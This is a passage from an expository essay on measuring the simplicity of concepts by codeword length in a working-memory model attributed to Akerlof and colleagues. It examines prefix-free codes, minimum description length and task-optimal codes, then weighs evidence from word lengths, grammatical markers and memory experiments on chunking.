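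Conversely, for any set of positive frequencies, a best prefix-free code must be undominated, because a code that dominated it would have a shorter expected length. Choosing an undominated code therefore amounts to choosing weights for the features, where each extra digit in a feature's codeword halves its weight.

We can recover the frequencies only approximately from an efficient code. For example, codeword lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 are best for frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, but also for 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.15.

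The weights describe how often an agent would have to use each feature for the code to suit that agent. They cannot be the probabilities that the features apply. Each picture of two pixels belongs to exactly seven of the fourteen features, so those probabilities add up to 7, while the weights add up to 1. A feature can apply to almost every picture and still have a tiny weight because the agent never needs it.

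In the 2024 model, whose codes need not be prefix-free, choosing a code sorts the features into a first band of two, a second of four, a third of eight and so on. This is coarser than choosing a set of weights. The code is the best one for any frequencies where no feature is less frequent than a feature in a later band. For example, two features with frequencies of 90 and 5 percent can both have one-digit codewords. *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths* objects to the common practice of calling log₂(1/*p*) the ideal length for an item of probability *p*. Without the prefix condition, and with the empty string allowed, the best codeword is never longer than that and is often shorter.

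### Separators and labels

The model counts only the digits of the codewords in the agent's working memory. It leaves out several things the agent would need in practice, including where each codeword ends. *Random Permutation Codes* (2024) describes two ways to mark the boundaries, a separation symbol and a prefix-free code. *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (2025) notes that the prefix condition matters less when someone compresses a single block whose start and end are known. This applies to an agent with only one codeword in mind, but an agent that combines several still needs a way to tell where each one ends.

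The free boundaries can hold a lot of information. Six binary digits have 64 possible values. A codeword may or may not end at each of the five gaps between them, which multiplies the possibilities by 32. Six units of working memory can therefore hold any of 2,048 different contents, as many as eleven ordinary bits.

An agent could mark the boundaries between codewords by adding a digit after each digit to show whether the codeword ends there. This would double the length of every codeword but keep their order from simple to complex. The H beside an I would take twelve units instead of six, still far fewer than fifty. The length saved by leaving out boundaries matters less in long messages. *Universal Compression with Side Information from a Correlated Source* (2019) compares codes that must work without knowing the source's statistics in advance, and finds that dropping the prefix condition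 makes almost no difference. But the agent's working memory holds only a few short strings.

The agent also has to know which region each codeword describes. The model doesn't count these region labels, although they can contain much more information than the codewords. In one of their proofs, Akerlof and colleagues count the one-digit codewords available for a column of a hundred pixels. The column has 5,050 regions, each with two one-digit codewords, which makes 10,100 pairs of a codeword and a region. Telling all the pairs apart takes fourteen binary digits, but the model counts only the single digit in the codeword.

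A board of five by ten pixels has 825 rectangular regions, so a label of fixed length needs ten binary digits. If these labels counted toward the total, the H beside an I would take 26 units. The fifty pixels would still take fifty units if the agent went through them in a fixed order, which requires no labels. Chunking the board into letters would still save memory, but the advantage would fall from about eight to one to about two to one.

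### One code for all sizes of region

Akerlof and colleagues use a separate code for each size of region "for expositional ease" and say that their conclusions also hold with a single code, although measuring a long line would take somewhat more memory. But a single code would no longer guarantee that pixels have short codewords.

For the two-pixel picture, a single code must give different strings to the two pixel colours and the fourteen features of the pair. An efficient code for these sixteen features has two codewords of four digits, and these could be the ones for "white" and "black". An agent with L = 2 would then have as many units of memory as there are pixels, but it couldn't load either pixel. The first part of Proposition 1, that such an agent can deduce everything in one step, would be false.

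If we also assume that the pixel colours keep the one-digit codewords, no other feature can have one, and every chunk takes up at least two units of memory. An agent with L = 2 could then load two pixels or one two-digit chunk, but not a chunk together with anything else. It could therefore never deduce that a two-by-two grid is white, which would require at least three units. So a single code can preserve the general idea that chunking saves memory, but not every conclusion at the same capacity.

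### The cost of working out whether a feature applies

A codeword is useful only if the agent knows which pictures it stands for. For a five-by-five grid, writing down an arbitrary feature from scratch takes 33,554,432 yes-or-no answers, one for each picture. An efficient code can give a one-digit codeword to a feature with no pattern, but only because the agent keeps those answers outside working memory. The model puts no limit on how much the agent can store there.

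Requiring an efficient code also doesn't account for computation. Once the agent has loaded enough pixels, it can tell in one step whether the number of white pixels is prime, as easily for ten thousand pixels as for four. The length of the codeword for this feature doesn't depend on how much counting and division is involved.

In the July 2026 version, Akerlof and colleagues give an example that separates the difficulty of reaching a conclusion from the length of its codeword. Ms Lodge is deciding whether to rent a house. She knows whether it is urban, whether it is close to cafes, and whether it has a garden and a garage. The house must have a garage, and it must be either urban and close to cafes or suburban with a garden. If she can draw on only two facts at once and has no other concepts, she can't establish that a house is worth renting, because that depends on three facts. She can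 do it once she has concepts for "good urban location" and "good suburban location", each of which depends on two facts.

"The house is worth renting" is one of the 65,534 features of a four-pixel picture, so its codeword in an efficient code could have from one to fifteen digits. Even a one-digit codeword would not help the agent deduce this conclusion in the 2024 model, because there a conclusion takes up no room until the agent uses it. The agent would still need to load enough facts to establish the conclusion, or have short codewords for the intermediate steps.

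Akerlof and colleagues compare the search for such intermediate concepts to circuit design, in which engineers break a complicated yes-or-no rule into simpler parts. Ms Lodge's rule takes four "and" or "or" operations and one "not". Counting these operations would be another way to measure the rule's complexity, and the count would stay the same if the rule's codeword changed. Akerlof and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Oprea, who found that a rule is harder to carry out when people must keep track of more elements at once.

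## Which features come out simple when the code is fitted to use?

An efficient code can give its shortest codewords to features that the agent never thinks about. To rule this out, we have to specify the code's purpose. It could keep the average codeword short, limit the total resources needed to define and use codewords, or let the agent do a particular task with little working memory. Each standard gives some features shorter codewords than others, but which features get them can depend on the standard.

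### Short codewords for frequent features

If an agent's codewords only have to be distinct, as in the 2024 model, it minimizes expected length by ranking its features from most to least used and assigning them strings from shortest to longest. Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *The optimality of word lengths*, call this arrangement rank ordering. For example, suppose a feature with a frequency of 30 percent has a four-digit codeword and a feature with a frequency of 10 percent has a one-digit codeword. Swapping the two codewords lowers the average length by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 digits.

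If the code must also be prefix-free, a feature that accounts for a fraction *p* of uses should have a codeword of about log₂(1/*p*) digits. That is about ten digits for a feature that accounts for one use in a thousand, and about twenty for one that accounts for one use in a million.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Entropy, and Short Codes*, reaches the same rule by treating each digit as the answer to a yes-or-no question. He calls short words "a conserved resource" and applies the idea to everyday vocabulary. "Chair" has one syllable, while the narrower "recliner" and the broader "furniture" have three each. Of the three, people mostly talk about chairs, because nearly all chairs serve the same purpose and call for the same movements. Psychologists call "chair" a basic-level category, and Yudkowsky says such categories tend to have short names, with exceptions.

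A frequent combination of features can merit its own codeword even if each feature already has the shortest possible codeword. The following example is adapted from a reader's comment under Yudkowsky's post. Suppose seven pixels in eight are white, regardless of their neighbours' colour. Coded separately, each pixel takes at least one digit, so a pair takes at least two. If "both white" instead has a one-digit codeword, and the other three pairs have codewords of two, three and three digits, the average falls to 87/64, or about 1.36 digits per pair. The agent saves memory by treating "both white" as a unit, even though the two pixels' colours are independent.

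### Using a feature is different from its applying

In these rules, frequency again means how often the agent uses a codeword, not how often the feature applies. Every chair is a piece of furniture, so "furniture" applies at least as often as "chair", but "furniture" is the longer word.

The rules also take the frequencies as given. Petrini and colleagues defend this assumption for words. Someone talking about kitchen appliances may have to mention the refrigerator many times, and can't say "oven" instead just because it is shorter. But they can shorten "refrigerator" to "fridge".

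The assumption is less safe for an agent that can describe the same picture in several ways. If "H" has a short codeword, the agent will use it often, which justifies the short codeword. If "upright stroke" and "crossbar" have short codewords instead, the agent may describe the letter by its parts and hardly ever use "H". Each code can then be the best one for the habits it produces, so minimising expected length need not single out one code.

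### The cost of a badly fitted code

In the four-feature example, a second agent met the mixed pairs most often. It needed 2.625 digits per pair with the first agent's code, but 1.75 with a code of its own. The difference of 0.875 digits is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how badly a code fits the actual frequencies. If *p* is the actual frequency of each feature, and *q* the frequency for which the code would be ideal, the divergence is the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) over all features.

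| Feature | Second agent's frequency, *p* | Length in first agent's code | Frequency this length suits, *q* | *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white, then black | 1/2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1 |
| black, then white | 1/4 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.25 |
| both white | 1/8 | 1 | 1/2 | −0.25 |
| both black | 1/8 | 2 | 1/4 | −0.125 |
| Total | 1 | | 1 | 0.875 |

The agent saves digits on the two features with negative entries, because their codewords are shorter than their frequencies warrant. These savings never exceed the losses, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if *p* and *q* are the same. It is infinite if the agent needs a feature to which the code gives no weight, because that feature has no codeword.

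A code can be a reasonable compromise between agents even if it isn't the best code for any of them. The fixed-length code, which uses two digits for every pair, averages only 0.25 digits more for each of the two agents than that agent's own best code.

Without the prefix condition, a badly fitted code adds fewer extra digits in this example. The second agent's best code would average 1.25 digits, and a code with the first agent's ordering would average 1.75, which is 0.5 more. Only the order of the features matters in such a code, so an agent's best code remains the best if its surroundings change without changing that order.

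### Rank in memory

Dessalles (2011), in *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance*, also measures simplicity by order. He starts from algorithmic information theory, which measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, but he requires the computer running the program to be the observer, with all that person knows and can work out. The complexity of something familiar is then the length of its address in the observer's memory.

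If the memory is a list, the first item needs no digits because it is the default, the next two need one digit, the next four need two, and so on. Dessalles notes that these addresses are not prefix-free, so something else has to mark where each one ends. He illustrates the method with ten US presidents, ranked by the number of results a search engine returned for their names. The last column of the table shows log₂(1/*p*), with each president's frequency *p* taken as his share of the combined results for all ten.

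| President | Search results (millions) | Digits by rank | log₂(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 263 | 0 | 1.0 |
| George W. Bush | 63.3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| John Kennedy | 57.5 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Bill Clinton | 46.2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| George H. W. Bush | 6.3 | 3 | 6.4 |

The two measures give the same order but different distances. Kennedy and Clinton are one digit apart by rank, though their frequencies are close. Obama and the elder Bush are three digits apart by rank and more than five by frequency. If frequency were inversely proportional to rank, the two measures would differ only by a constant.

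Search results are a rough substitute for what is in someone's memory. The elder Bush, for example, ranks too low because many pages about him leave out his middle initial. Dessalles (2008) calls the method somewhat crude in *Conceptual Complexity*, where he applies it to features, or concepts. For most people, the giant panda is a simpler concept than the Arabian babbler, a bird, because it ranks higher in their memory. He also warns against confusing a concept with a thing it applies to. "Window" is a simple concept, but a particular window is complex because the observer must pick it out from all the others.

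The agent's code stays fixed in the 2024 model, but Dessalles measures a concept's complexity in the current context, so the complexity can change within a conversation. The complexity of "hot dog" could be the logarithm of its rank in a list of typical meals, or of its rank in short-term memory, where something just mentioned would presumably be near the top.

### When does a new codeword pay for itself?

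None of these rules accounts for the agent having to learn what a codeword means. Minimum description length (MDL) does, because it includes the length of the hypothesis as well as the length of the data. The statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978, and Peter Grünwald's 2007 textbook, *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains it in detail. The simplest form of MDL is the two-part code. For an agent choosing a vocabulary, the hypothesis is the list of codewords with their definitions, and the data are the pictures it has to record.

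Suppose the agent keeps seeing the letter H on a five-by-five grid. Recording the pixels takes 25 digits each time. A three-digit codeword saves 22 digits per use, but the agent must first record the 25-pixel pattern it stands for.

| Times the agent meets the H | Pixels only | With a codeword |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 + 3 = 28 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 + 6 = 31 |
| 10 | 250 | 25 + 30 = 55 |

The codeword reduces the total description length from the second use onward. A longer codeword needs more uses to do this. One with twenty digits saves only five units per use, so it reduces the total only from the sixth use onward.

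The calculation assumes that the agent can tell without any extra digits whether it is reading a codeword or a row of pixels. If it can't, every entry needs a mark. For example, an entry starting with 0 could continue with 25 pixels, and the codeword for H could be one of the three-digit strings starting with 1. Any other picture then takes 26 units. If the agent records a hundred pictures, the codeword reduces the total length only if at least six of them show an H. A short codeword for one feature makes the codes for the others slightly longer, as Kraft's inequality requires.

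A feature that covers several pictures takes more units to define and saves fewer each time it is used. If "H" stands for 32 different shapes, as it might in handwriting, listing them all takes 800 units. Each time the agent sees an H, it uses three digits for the codeword and five more to say which shape it saw, which saves 17 units. The total saving first exceeds 800 units at the 48th use. If the agent can state a rule that covers all 32 shapes in fewer than 800 units, the saving exceeds the length of the definition sooner.

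MDL excludes many features that an efficient code would allow to be simple. One example is a feature that consists of half of all possible five-by-five pictures, picked at random. Defining it can take about 33 million digits. Once the agent knows that the feature applies, it still needs 24 digits to identify the picture, and the codeword itself takes at least one, so the agent saves nothing however often it uses the feature. MDL therefore excludes the feature because it doesn't help the agent record pictures in fewer digits, but a short codeword for it could still be very useful if the agent's income depended on whether the feature applied.

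MDL also differs from the 2024 model by counting everything the agent writes down, including the definitions, over all the pictures it records. The 2024 model counts only the codewords in use at each moment. An agent with ample storage and a small working memory might therefore benefit from a codeword that MDL would rule out.

### The best code for a task

Akerlof and colleagues expect codes to change with experience, and so they ask what would make one code better than another. Their answer depends on the task rather than on frequency. A task τ consists of a set of pictures the agent may face and a set of features it has to identify. For a code C, L_min(τ, C) is the smallest working memory capacity with which the agent can complete the task for every one of these pictures. A code is optimal for the task if it makes this number as small as possible:

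C\*(τ) = arg min L_min(τ, C), taken over all codes C.

The task standard depends on the most demanding picture rather than the average one. Suppose 999 boards in a thousand show an H and the other shows a Q, and the agent has to recognise both. Minimising expected length would give H the shorter codeword. The task standard counts both letters equally, because the only test is whether the agent can manage each board with the memory it has.

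A task usually has many optimal codes. For example, the agent can measure a line in six units whether its codewords for partial lines have one, two or three digits, so these lengths are equally good for the task when the agent uses this method.

The optimal code depends on the task, since some pairs of tasks have no optimal code in common (Proposition 2). In the proof, the agent must always identify the exact picture on a column of a hundred pixels.

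1. If the task includes only one picture, a capacity of two is enough. The agent gives one-digit codewords to the exact pattern of the picture's top two pixels, its top three, and so on. It deduces the top two pixels from their colours, then repeatedly loads the latest codeword with the next pixel, until it reaches the hundredth.
2. If the task includes all 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, no code makes a capacity of two enough. The agent would have to deduce each picture from two one-digit codewords. There are 10,100 combinations of a region and a one-digit codeword, and so at most 10,100², or about 102 million, ways to choose two of them. The number of pictures has 31 digits.
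3. Now add pictures to the task one at a time. At some point, a picture, call it *j*, raises the required capacity from two to three. Compare the task that includes all the pictures before *j* with the task that includes only *j*. For each of them, an optimal code needs a capacity of two. If the same code were optimal for both, it would also handle all the pictures up to *j* with a capacity of two, which contradicts the choice of *j*.

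The conflict arises because there are few short codewords. If every feature could have a one-digit codeword, a single code would be optimal for every task. But each size of region has only two one-digit codewords, so a code that assigns them to all-white regions can't also assign them to letters. Akerlof and colleagues suggest that this is why one person might excel at chess and another at Go. The proposition shows that some tasks conflict in this way, but not that most do.

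The picture in the first step of the proof can be anything, including random noise. If an agent's only task is to identify that picture, an optimal code can make the noise in the picture's top fifty pixels as simple as any feature can be. Fitting a code to a task gives shorter codewords to the features the task needs, whether or not they have a pattern another agent would notice.

### Do languages give short words to frequent meanings?

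One way to check whether real codes fit their use is to look at languages. A word's length belongs to a public code and isn't the same as the space its meaning takes up in working memory, so it is only indirect evidence about the code in the agent's head. But speakers face a similar problem, because they have few short words and many things to say.

The linguist George Zipf observed in the 1930s that frequent words tend to be shorter, a pattern now called the law of abbreviation. *When iconicity stands in the way of abbreviation* notes that the pattern holds in every spoken language researchers have tested, including 986 in one study of written words. However, the same paper reports no such effect for figurative signals.

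The correlation alone doesn't show that speakers have shortened the words they use most. Someone hitting keys at random, including the space bar, would also produce short words more often than long ones, because each extra letter makes a word less likely. Petrini and colleagues point this out but reject random typing as a model of language because people don't choose sounds or letters at random.

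They measure instead how close each language comes to rank ordering. Their score is

Ψ = (L_r − L) ÷ (L_r − L_min),

where L is the actual average length, weighted by frequency, L_r is the average if the existing lengths were assigned to words at random, and L_min is the average if the most frequent word had the shortest of these lengths, the next most frequent the next shortest, and so on. A perfectly ordered language scores 100 percent and a random one about zero. In the four-feature example, the second agent using the first agent's code would score (2.25 − 2.625) ÷ (2.25 − 1.75), or −75 percent, worse than chance.

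In parallel texts from 20 languages and recordings from 46, the averages were 62 and 67 percent for length in written characters, depending on the source, and 65 percent for spoken duration. Real vocabularies therefore fit their use much better than chance, but far from perfectly.

Languages do much worse when compared with the shortest strings their alphabets allow. An earlier measure of this kind gave an average of 30 percent if words only have to be distinct, and 40 percent if a listener must be able to separate words that run together without breaks. One reason is that many short strings are unpronounceable. A language can therefore give shorter words to more frequent meanings and still fail the 2024 model's efficiency requirement because it leaves short strings unused.

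### Frequency or predictability?

A word can be rare overall but easy to predict where it occurs. In *Word lengths are optimized for efficient communication*, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) found that a word's average information content, or surprisal, predicted its length much better than its frequency did in a study of ten languages. A word's surprisal in a given place is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is now its probability given the words before it. "Butter" has high surprisal in "a ton of butter", an example from a summary by the US National Science Foundation, because the preceding words make it hard to predict.

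The two predictions follow from different aims. If the aim is to keep speech short, only frequency matters, because each word adds its frequency times its length to the average length, whatever the context. Surprisal matters if the aim is to give the listener information at a steady rate.

Later work has weakened the 2011 result. Stephan Meylan and Thomas Griffiths argued in 2021 that it depends on how the data are prepared, such as how computers store accented letters and which unconventional word forms count as words. In *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length*, Levshina (2022) doubts that the short sequences of written words used to estimate predictability match what people process, since speakers come to treat words that often occur together as single units.

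Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths*, repeated the comparison on Wikipedia text in 13 languages, using neural language models to estimate surprisal. Their main analysis covered the 25,000 most frequent words in each language. When they weighted each word's prediction error by its frequency, frequency predicted length better than surprisal in every language. Frequency also correlated more strongly with length in every language except English, where the rank correlation was 0.09 for frequency and 0.21 for surprisal. The surprisal correlation fell to 0.14 after they changed how the model split words into pieces.

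They also corrected the theory behind the 2011 prediction. Suppose a word has a surprisal of 2 bits in ten contexts and 24 bits in an eleventh, all equally likely, and that the ideal rate is 2 bits per letter. Its average surprisal is 4 bits, so the ideal rate gives a length of two letters. But at that length, the rate is far too high in the eleventh context, and the average squared deviation from the ideal rate is 10. With seven letters, it is about 2.9. The corrected formula, which accounts for how surprisal varies across contexts, still predicted real word lengths less well than frequency did.

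Surprisal predicts word length less well when better language models estimate it. Pimentel and colleagues found that estimates from poor models track word frequency more closely, which may explain why estimates from the older models used in 2011 predicted length so well. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) corrected an error in the usual way of calculating word probabilities, which also made surprisal a worse predictor of length.

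On this evidence, frequency now has the stronger case, which favours minimising expected length over keeping the information rate steady, but the question isn't settled. When Pimentel and colleagues included all the words in their test data, surprisal had the higher rank correlation in Italian, Spanish and Russian as well, though rare words dominate that comparison. Their sample is also limited to written text and skewed towards Eurasian languages.

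### Grammatical markers

Grammar allows a more direct comparison with log₂(1/*p*), because each language marks only a few meanings of a given kind. In *The forms and meanings of grammatical markers support efficient communication*, Mollica, Bacon and colleagues (2021) studied number in 37 languages, tense in 157, and evidentiality in 184 (evidentiality marks how the speaker knows something, such as by sight or hearsay). They also collected the markers themselves for 33, 33 and 31 of these languages, respectively.

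They assumed that people talk about *n* things with a frequency proportional to 1/*n*², for *n* up to ten. The singular then accounts for about 65 percent of uses. Its ideal length is about 0.6 digits, compared with 1.5 for a plural that covers everything else. In English, the singular has no ending and the plural adds "-s". In languages that leave one tense unmarked, that tense likewise tends overwhelmingly to be the most frequent one.

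Across the three samples, markers with shorter ideal lengths tended to have fewer letters, but individual languages varied widely. The table shows some of the paper's examples with four or more markers. (With only two, a correlation can only be 1 or −1, so it says little.)

| Language | What it marks | Markers | Correlation between ideal and actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larike | number | 4 | 1.00 |
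| Zulu | tense | 5 | 0.88 |
| Sursurunga | number | 5 | 0.44 |
| Murrinh-Patha | number | 4 | 0.16 |
| Barasano | evidentiality | 4 | −0.09 |

Mollica and colleagues also asked which meanings a language marks. Marking more distinctions gives the listener more information but makes the system more complex. Russian distinguishes one from many, while Murrinh-Patha also has separate markers for two and for a few. Both systems, like most of the 15 number systems in the sample, come close to the best possible trade-off, but at different points along it. Two communities that talk about quantities equally often can therefore single out different features and still each have a system that fits its use well.

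### Whose use?

Mollica and colleagues assumed the same frequencies for every culture, which they describe as a first approximation. They estimated the frequencies for tense from social media and from how often adverbs such as "yesterday" occur in English books. The frequencies for evidentiality came from a single collection of Quechua texts. A low correlation could therefore mean that a language fits its use badly, or that its speakers talk about different things from the people in these sources.

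Another reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that chairs stand out because they are useful to humans, and that a dolphin would find the category absurd. Any fitted code carries information about the world, because what an agent uses depends partly on what it meets. But what it uses also depends on what it pays attention to and what it is trying to do.

Two agents can look at the same boards and need opposite codes. Suppose a new agent looks at the same pairs as the first agent in the four-feature example, but treats white-white as background and thinks only about pairs that contain black. Black-black is twice as common as each mixed pair, so it accounts for half of the new agent's uses and each mixed pair for a quarter. If the new agent keeps a prefix-free code for all four features, its best code gives one digit to "both black" and three to "both white", which was the first agent's simplest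 feature, with a one-digit codeword.

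## Does human thinking behave as if features had codeword lengths?

Psychologists can test two claims of the 2024 model. The first is that working memory has a limit on the total length of the codewords in it, and the second is that some features have shorter codewords than others. Researchers can't observe codewords directly, so they have to infer their lengths from what people remember and how quickly they learn. Memory experiments mainly provide evidence about the limit, and category-learning experiments about differences in codeword length.

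### Chunks and bits

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) asked whether short-term memory holds a fixed amount of information. In the experiments he discussed, people heard a list of items once and tried to repeat it. A binary digit carries one bit, a decimal digit about 3.3 bits, and a word picked at random from a thousand about ten bits. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, or 23 bits. If 23 bits were the limit, people would be able to repeat 23 binary digits but only two or three words.

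| Item | Bits per item | Span if the limit were 23 bits | Actual span | Bits in the actual span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary digit | 1 | 23 | about 9 | 9 |
| decimal digit | 3.3 | 7 | about 7 | 23 |
| one of 1,000 words | 10 | 2 or 3 | about 5 | 50 |

Miller concluded that the span is "almost independent of the number of bits per chunk". A chunk is the largest unit that the person recognises as meaningful. According to *The Magical Number Seven* (2015), a summary of his work, a spoken word is one chunk for someone who knows the language, but as many chunks as it has speech sounds for someone who doesn't.

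This is hard to reconcile with the constraint length(W) ≤ L. The more items there are to tell apart, the longer their codewords have to be, so the span should shrink quickly. If a listener had a separate efficient code for each kind of list, the two binary digits would have one-digit codewords, while the thousand words would have codewords averaging 8.0 digits. A memory with room for nine binary digits would then usually hold only one word, but people manage about five.

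The constraint survives if people don't switch codes to suit the list. *One Minute Every Moment*, a forum post, compares chunks to the codewords of a Huffman code, which is the best prefix-free code for a given set of frequencies. The post suggests that the items in experiments like Miller's had codewords of about the same length. "Zero" and "one" are ordinary words in a large vocabulary, and they may take up as much memory as other common words even when the list contains nothing else. If nine binary digits take up the same memory as five words, the average word takes up 1.8 times as much as a binary digit, rather than eight or ten times as much.

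This reply means giving up a different idea, that the smallest pieces of a picture have the shortest possible codewords. Sidney Smith, whose feat Miller reported, taught himself to turn each group of three binary digits into one octal digit (0 to 7). *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Norris, Kalm and Hall, 2019) reports that Smith could remember about 12 octal digits, and so about 36 binary ones.

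Suppose that L = 12 and each binary digit takes one unit, like a pixel in the 2024 model. There are eight possible groups of three binary digits. The shortest distinct codewords for them are two of one digit, four of two digits and two of three digits, an average of two digits. Twelve units would therefore hold about six groups, or 18 binary digits, half of what Smith remembered. With a prefix-free code he would have gained nothing, because eight equally common groups need three-digit codewords. Since random digits have no pattern to exploit, Smith's method could triple his span only if each digit had been taking up far more room than it needed, and an efficient code rules that out for pixels. The basic model of 2026, in which every fact takes up one unit, fits his result better.

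Even so, the number of chunks is only roughly constant. Nelson Cowan has put it at three to five rather than seven. In an experiment that Norris and colleagues describe, Zhijian Chen and Cowan taught people pairs of words such as "brick, hat" and then gave them lists to recall. When the scoring ignored word order, people recalled twice as many words with four pairs as with four single words, as a limit on chunks would imply. But when words had to be in the right position, longer lists were harder even if they had no more chunks, as though a pair took up somewhat more room than a single word.

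### Chess positions

Akerlof and colleagues rely on a different experiment to show that people's codes differ. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it from memory. They tested only one master, one strong amateur and one beginner. With positions from real games, the master placed 16 of 24 pieces correctly and the beginner 4. With pieces scattered at random, the master had no advantage, and both did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

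In the model, the master has short codewords for configurations that occur often in games, such as a castled king behind its pawns. The beginner has to store each piece separately. Random boards rarely contain such configurations, so the master's codewords help little there.

Later experiments contradicted the finding that experts have no advantage on random boards. Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed these experiments in 1996 and found that strong players usually remember random positions somewhat better than weak ones, though the gap is much smaller than with real positions. This is consistent with the model, because a random board will sometimes contain two or three pieces in a familiar arrangement, and a player with more short codewords will be able to use more of these chance arrangements.

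Chess is better evidence for chunking than for codeword length, because a master who could hold a fixed number of chunks, each taking up the same amount of memory, would show the same advantage. To support the 2024 constraint specifically, an experiment has to show that some familiar units take up less memory than others.

### Colours that come in pairs

Brady, Konkle and Alvarez (2009), in *Compression in Visual Working Memory*, came closest to such a test. They showed 20 people displays of four objects, each made of one coloured circle inside another. The eight colours appeared for one second. One second after they disappeared, a marker indicated one circle, and the person had to give its colour. Each person did 600 trials in ten blocks.

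For half of the participants, the colours were arranged at random. For the other half, certain pairs, such as red inside blue, appeared often and made up about 80 percent of those shown. The random group remembered 2.7 colours on average, while the other group remembered 5.4 by the ninth block. In the tenth block, Brady and colleagues stopped favouring these pairs without warning, and the second group's score fell to 3.0.

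People's errors suggest that they were not just remembering one colour of each pair and guessing the other. If they had been, then when a rare pair came up they would have tended to report the usual partner of the neighbouring colour. Only 9 percent of errors on rare pairs were of this kind, which is less than chance. People also remembered rare pairs better when the rest of the display consisted of frequent ones, as expected if the frequent pairs left more room in memory.

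Brady and colleagues then estimated how many binary digits people were holding in memory. They modelled an observer who counts the pairs, starting as if each possible pair had already appeared 34 times, and gives frequent pairs shorter codewords. A rough version of their calculation, using codewords of the ideal length, log₂(1/*p*), gives about 3.1 digits for a frequent pair and about 6.8 for a rare one after nine blocks.

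| Group | Average digits per colour | Colours remembered | Total digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| regular pairs, block 9 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| same people, block 10 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| random colours | 3.0 | 2.7 | 8.0 |

The number of colours remembered nearly halved between the ninth and tenth blocks, but the total number of digits stayed the same. A limit on total codeword length would produce this pattern. Across blocks, the correlation between average codeword length and colours remembered was −0.96.

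The match is partly due to the choice of 34, which Brady and colleagues picked because it fitted the data best. If the observer had learned the true frequencies exactly, a frequent pair would take 2.2 digits and a rare one 8.5, and the total would jump from about 8 digits in the ninth block to about 12 in the tenth. But the researchers also found that the correlation stays high for a wide range of starting values. A model in which people either treat a pair as one chunk or don't, and are more likely to do so the more frequent the pair is, gave almost as strong a correlation (−0.90). So the experiment doesn't show whether a frequent pair has a short codeword or is just more likely to be treated as one chunk.

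The score is also an idealisation, because it converts the percentage of correct answers into a number of colours, as if people remembered some perfectly and others not at all. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead remember all eight with some uncertainty. *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory* is part of a line of research that explores this possibility and explains errors as the result of doing as well as possible with a limited capacity. In the 2024 model, by contrast, a codeword is either in working memory or not.

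### Where the rest of the chunk is

Ngiam, Brissenden and Awh (2019) repeated the study in *“Memory compression” effects in visual working memory are contingent on explicit long-term memory*, with 64 people across two experiments. They found the same improvement, but only among people who could name every pair when tested at the end. Brady and colleagues had found no difference between people who noticed the pairs and people who didn't, but in their first experiment only three people in the relevant group hadn't noticed them.

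Ngiam and colleagues conclude that working memory held no more than before. They think people recognised a pair, kept one item or a label for it in mind, and retrieved the colours from long-term memory when needed. Retrieval takes time, and in an earlier study they cite, the benefit appeared only when people had more than about a second to answer. Reliance on retrieval would also help to explain why two other teams found no benefit from showing the same display repeatedly. People in those studies only had to say whether something had changed, so they had less reason to consult long-term memory.

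*Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* extends the idea to words and letters. Someone who remembers "fbicbsibmirs" as FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS holds four labels in working memory, and the letters stay in long-term memory until they are needed. That person should be slower to report a single letter than with a random string, because they have to unpack the chunk first.

This objection to Brady and colleagues is about what to call working memory. It hardly weakens the 2024 model, in which a codeword is such a label and its meaning is stored elsewhere and isn't counted, though the model does leave out the time it takes to retrieve that meaning. The more serious problem is that if every label takes up one place in memory, whatever it stands for, then all codewords have the same length and experiments have no differences to detect.

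### Compression or repair?

Mathy and Feldman (2012), in *What's magic about magic numbers?*, defined a chunk as a unit in a maximally compressed code. They asked people to recall lists of digits that contained rising or falling runs, such as 2-3-4-5 or 8-6-4. The number of digits people could recall depended on how many runs the list had, and the limit was about three or four runs. For lists of ordinary regularity, this comes to about seven digits. Miller's limit of seven and Cowan's limit of four could therefore be the same limit, measured before and after compression.

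People can also do this with patterns they have never practised. In *Chunk Formation in Immediate Memory and How It Relates to Data Compression*, Chekaf, Cowan and Mathy (2016) had untrained participants recall short sequences of items that could be associated with one another. Participants remembered about three items when the sequence had no structure, and the number rose linearly as structure was added. Recall was highest when the items also came in an order that made the structure easy to use. Since these associations were new, long-term memory of particular chunks can't explain the whole benefit.

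However, better recall of regular lists doesn't prove that they take up less room in memory. Norris and colleagues point to another explanation, called redintegration. Someone who hears "oil can" may store the two words separately. If the memory of "can" has faded by the time of recall, knowing the phrase helps to restore it. The familiar pair is then easier to recall, even though it takes up as much room as any other two words.

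The two explanations predict different results for the unrelated words in the list. People should recall those words better if a pair takes up less room and leaves more for them, but not if the pair is only easier to repair. Norris and colleagues tested this in six experiments with 28 people each.

In the first two experiments, people saw seven words, including up to three familiar pairs, while repeating "the" aloud to keep them from rehearsing the words. They then chose which of two words had been in the list. In the first experiment they were right about 80 percent of the time for words from pairs and 73 percent for single words, and neither figure changed with the number of pairs. In the second, people trained on the pairs until they knew them perfectly, and the results were the same, as redintegration predicts.

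In the third experiment, people recalled the list aloud. They now recalled single words better when the list contained pairs, but not the pairs themselves. Most of the improvement came from words in fifth position in lists with three pairs, where the pairs left few places for a single word. Norris and colleagues therefore doubt that compression caused the improvement.

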